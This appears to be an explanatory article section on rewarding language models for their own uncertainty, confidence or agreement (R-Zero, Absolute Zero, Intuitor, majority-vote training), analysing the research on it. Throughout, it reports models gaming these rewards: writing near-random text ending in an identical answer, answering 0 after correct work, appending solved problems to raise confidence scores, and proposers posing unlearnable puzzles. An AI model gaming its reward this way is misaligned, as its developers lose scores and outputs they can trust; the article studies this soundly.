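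The rewards that fail on the alarm machine look better in one study of behavior. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared adults, children aged 8 to 12 and AI agents in the survival game Crafter. It measured the variety of situations each player visited, the average novelty of what happened (its measure of information gain) and the player's empowerment. All three rose with exploration progress in both children and adults. In children, variety and empowerment were more closely related to progress than information gain was. Variety increased quickly at first and then leveled off, while empowerment kept increasing.

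These are correlations, so they don't show that pursuing any of the three caused the progress. They are also compatible with the proofs. In Crafter, a player who reaches new places tends to find new materials and gain new abilities, so variety, knowledge and control increase together, whereas in the alarm machine an agent has to choose between them. Viteri and colleagues did not train agents on the alarm machine, and no published reply seems to include such an experiment yet.

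## What happens when language models are rewarded for their own uncertainty or confidence?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning on math problems, a training program usually samples several answers to each problem and gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. It then makes answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct ones score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all eight get the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

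Rewarding a language model for correct answers requires problems with known answers or a program that can check them. Both take human work, and for the hardest problems nobody may know the answer. Some designers therefore compute the reward from the model's own answers. One approach rewards a model for writing questions that another model is unsure about or often gets wrong, much as prediction-error rewards send an agent to places it can't predict. The opposite approach rewards a model for being confident or for giving the same answer across repeated attempts, which resembles rewarding an agent for low surprise.

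### Questions that split the solver

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of one model without any human-written problems. The Challenger writes math questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The program treats the most common answer as correct and computes p̂, the share of the ten answers that match it. The Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2·|p̂ − 1/2|,

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. Without the penalty, an even split earns 1, eight matching answers earn 0.4, and ten earn 0. The program then keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match, and trains the Solver to give the most common answer to each.

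Huang and colleagues call p̂ the Solver's accuracy, but the formula doesn't use the correct answer. For example, the answer to "How many natural numbers are less than 10?" is 9 or 10, depending on whether zero counts as a natural number. If the Solver gives each answer half the time, the Challenger earns about 0.75 on average, since ten sampled answers seldom split evenly. It would earn just as much for asking about the result of a coin toss. The natural-number question passes the filter 89% of the time, and the Solver then trains on whichever answer came up more often.

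The filter works better when the answers differ widely. If a question asks for an unknown number between 1 and 1,000, few of the ten answers will match, so the program will discard the question. Huang and colleagues point out that low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed. When they removed the filter, the model's average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

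Three rounds of this training raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, on seven math benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Questions from an untrained Challenger raised it only to 45.0, so training the Challenger accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

Meanwhile, the labels became less accurate. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The Solver's most common answer was right for 79% of the questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The first-round Solver scored 59% on first-round questions but 47% on third-round ones, which Huang and colleagues interpret to mean that the questions became harder. An increase in ambiguous questions could produce the same figures.

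In the fourth round, the model's math scores dropped. Wrong labels are probably not the only cause, because a smaller, 0.6-billion-weight model began to decline when about 71% of its labels were still correct, while the larger one kept improving until only about 49% were. When a single model both wrote and answered the questions, its scores fell after the first round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it answers its own questions.

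*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools, argues that R-Zero's reward captures only how confused the solver is, not whether a problem would improve its tool use. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the question-writer for disagreement among several solvers. Whether this excludes ambiguous questions depends on how the program measures disagreement. If every solver answers 9 half the time and 10 half the time, their single answers will often differ even though their answer distributions are identical.

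### Tasks that a computer can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one model write programming tasks and solve them. Each task involves a Python program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out one of the three from the others. A code executor runs the programs, so the correct answer doesn't depend on what the solver believes. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

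r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s is 0 or 1.

According to *CompassPlay* (2026), a common way to reward difficulty is to give the task proposer one minus the solver's success rate. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. Zhao, Wu and colleagues say they want moderately difficult tasks, but their formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never solves.

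An unanswerable task earns no reward, because no attempt succeeds. Tasks with several correct answers are not a problem. For example, if the solver must find an input, the executor accepts any input that produces the right output.

To exclude random programs, the system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. Zhao, Wu and colleagues stop at two runs to save computation. Half the time, a program that tosses a fair coin would give the same result twice and pass this check.

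Running each program more times would not exclude one that is predictable in principle but too complicated for the solver. For example, a program might carry out a long pseudorandom calculation and return only the last bit. The executor gets the same output every time, but a solver that can't follow the calculation has to guess. With eight guesses, the proposer's reward averages about 0.5, and it can write another such program for the next task. Like the encrypted zeros, these puzzles have true answers, but the solver learns almost nothing from them.

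*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a general problem in which a challenger with enough freedom can pose a question that the solver will answer correctly with some fixed probability, whatever the solver does. If the challenger's reward is highest at that probability, no other question can earn it a higher reward.

Absolute Zero's training nevertheless raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and math benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 human-selected math problems, scored 48.6.

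Other designs change what the proposer earns or where the answers come from. CompassPlay keeps the checker but rewards the proposer for the direction in which its tasks move the solver, which is closer to rewarding learning progress. In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger writes questions from documents and earns more when the solver's answers vary. The correct answer comes from the document rather than a vote, so the labels don't follow the solver's mistakes, but the challenger could still ask about details barely worth learning.

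### Rewarding confidence and agreement

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward a model for its confidence in what it writes. Their method, Intuitor, uses a measure called self-certainty,

r = average over tokens of D(U‖p),

where p is the model's forecast for the next token and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a forecast of 50% for each earns 0 bits, while 90% for one and 10% for the other earns 0.74 bits. The reward is the same whichever token the model favors.

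A majority-vote reward depends only on final answers. The program samples several answers to a problem, then gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. TTRL, an early method of this kind, appeared in 2025.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 math problems with each type of reward. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved afterwards on two math benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH500) and two coding benchmarks.

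| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On math, training with either self-generated reward worked nearly as well as training with correct answers, and self-certainty did best on code. But some of these gains may come from clearer writing rather than better math. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, often produced repetitive nonsense before training and solved 9.0% of MATH500. After ten training steps with self-certainty, it solved 36.8%. It's unlikely to have learned that much math in ten steps, so it probably had much of the ability already and learned to give readable answers.

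Memorized problems may also explain the gains. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists such contamination among the explanations for gains from training without labels, and describes the question of when this training works as unsettled.

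### How a vote can raise accuracy without new knowledge

Suppose that on 70 out of 100 problems, a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it gives the correct one 30% of the time. The model's accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it will get the first 70 problems right every time and the other 30 wrong every time, so its accuracy will rise to 70%.

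He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that majority-vote training converges to this result if the most common answer stays the same and training keeps making it more likely. Let p be the probability of that answer. If the program fully optimized the reward from one vote, p would become

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model. With β = 1, an answer with a probability of 60% would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97% over three such rounds. Real training moves only part of the way at each step. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result and points out that the process is the same when the most common answer is wrong.

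To observe this directly, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding it for giving high probability to its own text. On 22 of them, training made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

Training on one problem can still help with others. He et al. chose six problems on which the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. The model learned to solve two problems it had not trained on, where its confidence presumably favored the correct answer.

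### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran majority-vote training for longer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of math problems, sampling 32 answers to each problem, and tested it on three other sets. Peak accuracy was about double the untrained model's for every training set. For two of the training sets, it roughly matched the accuracy from training on correct answers.

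The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems and is more difficult. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps of training on it and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question, which earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers match. Training on correct answers kept improving the model past the point where majority-vote training failed.

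*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples in which Qwen2.5-3B could still solve a problem after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, but gave 0 as its final answer. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel, yet it earned the full reward for answering 0 both times.

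He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent such failures. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards, varying the sampling temperature, batch size, number of answers and penalty for changing the model. Nearly every setting eventually reduced accuracy, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

- Majority vote and self-certainty declined most slowly.
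- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the responses too short. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.90, but one of 100 tokens has only 0.37.
- Two rewards for low entropy, averaged over the tokens, led to repetitive text. Once a phrase has repeated several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so padding a response with repetitions lowers its average entropy.

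Zhao, Kang and colleagues rewarded a language model for self-certainty, a measure of its confidence in its answers. They found no exploitation of this reward when the model being trained also scored its own confidence. When a fixed copy of the original model did the scoring, the trained model learned to raise its score by appending an already-solved problem to each answer, and its accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps.

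Keeping the original model fixed had the opposite effect when the reward came from votes. Shafayat and colleagues collected the original model's most common answer to each problem in advance and used these answers as permanent labels. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. This may be because a confidence score covers the whole text, so a model can raise it by adding easy material. A fixed label rewards only one answer to each problem, so a model that answered 0 to everything would match few of the labels.

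Small training sets also prevented collapse. In He and colleagues' tests, accuracy stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model learned to exploit the reward. Even training on 32 problems for which almost all the votes were wrong improved its results on other tests. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model soon settles on one answer to each problem in a small set, so all its attempts get the same reward and further training has little effect. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, and it can easily earn more reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

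Shafayat and colleagues also delayed collapse by training on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Stopping training at the right time works too, but they used a small set of problems with known answers to find that time.

### Curiosity bonuses and varied answers

Rewards for confidence make a model's answers more alike. This can be a problem even when a checker supplies the main reward, because a model that has settled on one approach may stop trying others. *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, rewards correct answers and adds a bonus for responses with high perplexity. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average surprise per token, in bits. If the model gave each token it wrote a probability of 1/4, the average surprise is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4.

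The bonus favors unusual solutions among the correct ones, but it could also reward nonsense because nonsense is unusual. The checker reduces this risk because nonsense rarely leads to the right answer. A long, odd digression before a correct answer could still earn a larger bonus than a clear solution, unless the program limits the bonus or its weight.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) objects to calling such a bonus curiosity. It argues that curiosity requires an agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions through interaction, choose actions that should improve them further, and retain what it has learned. For open-ended research, the agent must also choose for itself what to investigate. CDE measures the model's surprise at its own words, so the bonus doesn't depend on anything the environment does.

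They make the same objection to methods that sample many answers or search through many lines of reasoning. These methods change a model's outputs but not its weights. At Box B, for example, a model could write "0" and "1" a thousand times each without learning which digit the box returns, but it would find out by pressing the box once.

One reply is that a language model can learn from observations in its context, the text it is currently processing, without any change to its weights. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may count as improving predictions through interaction, but they argue that the improvement is lost when the context is gone, and that nothing makes the model choose actions in order to learn. Elmoznino and colleagues trained a separate policy to choose such actions, though Amayuelas and colleagues note that it worked only when actions did not change the environment.

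Amayuelas and colleagues also propose behavioral tests for curiosity, although whether to reserve the word for these systems is partly a matter of definition. In one test, an agent chooses between actions about equally useful for its task. It should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when the experimenters remove the intrinsic reward. In another, the experimenters clear the agent's context. Its predictions should stay accurate if it keeps its long-term memory, but not if the experimenters erase that too.

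The first of these tests, the behavioral one, is stricter than the definition it accompanies. Amayuelas and colleagues' definition allows an agent to choose actions by expected prediction error, which can lead it to a noisy TV. An agent that preferred the TV to a more informative action would fail the test.

They cite AutoDiscovery as a system that nearly meets their requirements. It records a language model's belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data and uses the Bayesian surprise to decide which hypotheses to pursue.

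### What an external check changes

R-Zero's reward fails the noise test because the solver's votes on an ambiguous question can stay split even when it has nothing left to learn about it. If the solver trains on those votes, it may settle on one answer and end the reward, but that answer is arbitrary. Absolute Zero's executor excludes many such questions, but the proposer can still earn reward from programs that the solver can never learn to follow. Majority-vote rewards also fail the noise test, since a model whose answers always agree earns a reward of 1 for every answer indefinitely.

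Both question-writing rewards also fail the forgetting test. If a solver that gave the same answer ten times out of ten forgets how to solve the problem and splits its answers evenly between two, R-Zero's reward rises from 0 to 1. If the solver's success rate on an Absolute Zero task falls from seven in eight to one in eight, the proposer's reward rises from 0.125 to 0.875. Neither program directly rewards the solver for failing. R-Zero's Solver is a separate model that earns reward for matching the majority vote. Absolute Zero uses one model for both roles, but it compares solving rewards only with other solving rewards. Its stated objective, though, adds the proposing and solving rewards. If they have equal weight and s is the solver's success rate, their total is (1 − s) + s = 1 for any task the solver sometimes solves, so improving from one success in eight to seven leaves the total unchanged.

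A majority-vote reward falls if forgetting makes the model uncertain, but rises if it makes the model consistently wrong. Suppose 60% of the model's answers are correct and the rest share one wrong answer, so the average reward is 0.6. If the model then starts giving that wrong answer every time, the average rises to 1. If a checker rewarded only correct answers, the average would fall from 0.6 to 0.

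The self-made input test concerns who writes the puzzles. Challengers and proposers are designed to write them, so they can raise their reward by choosing puzzles that are hard for the wrong reasons. A checker ensures that the solver trains on correct answers, but not that the puzzles are worth solving.

He and colleagues tested a weaker kind of check on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct, which is much easier than finding one. Rewarding the model based on these judgments led to higher accuracy than rewarding it for giving high probability to its own text. After about 200 steps, the judgments became less accurate as the model learned to exploit them, but they later recovered while its solutions kept improving. He and colleagues class this reward as external because it relies on a calculation,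 although the same model does the checking. With one of the two prompts they tried, the check worked for a model trained to follow instructions but not for the base model.

Using a checker does not always produce larger early gains. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero had a higher math average than Absolute Zero, which uses a checker, with all four models tested. Absolute Zero did better on general reasoning with one of the models. These results come from the first three rounds, before R-Zero's scores fell.
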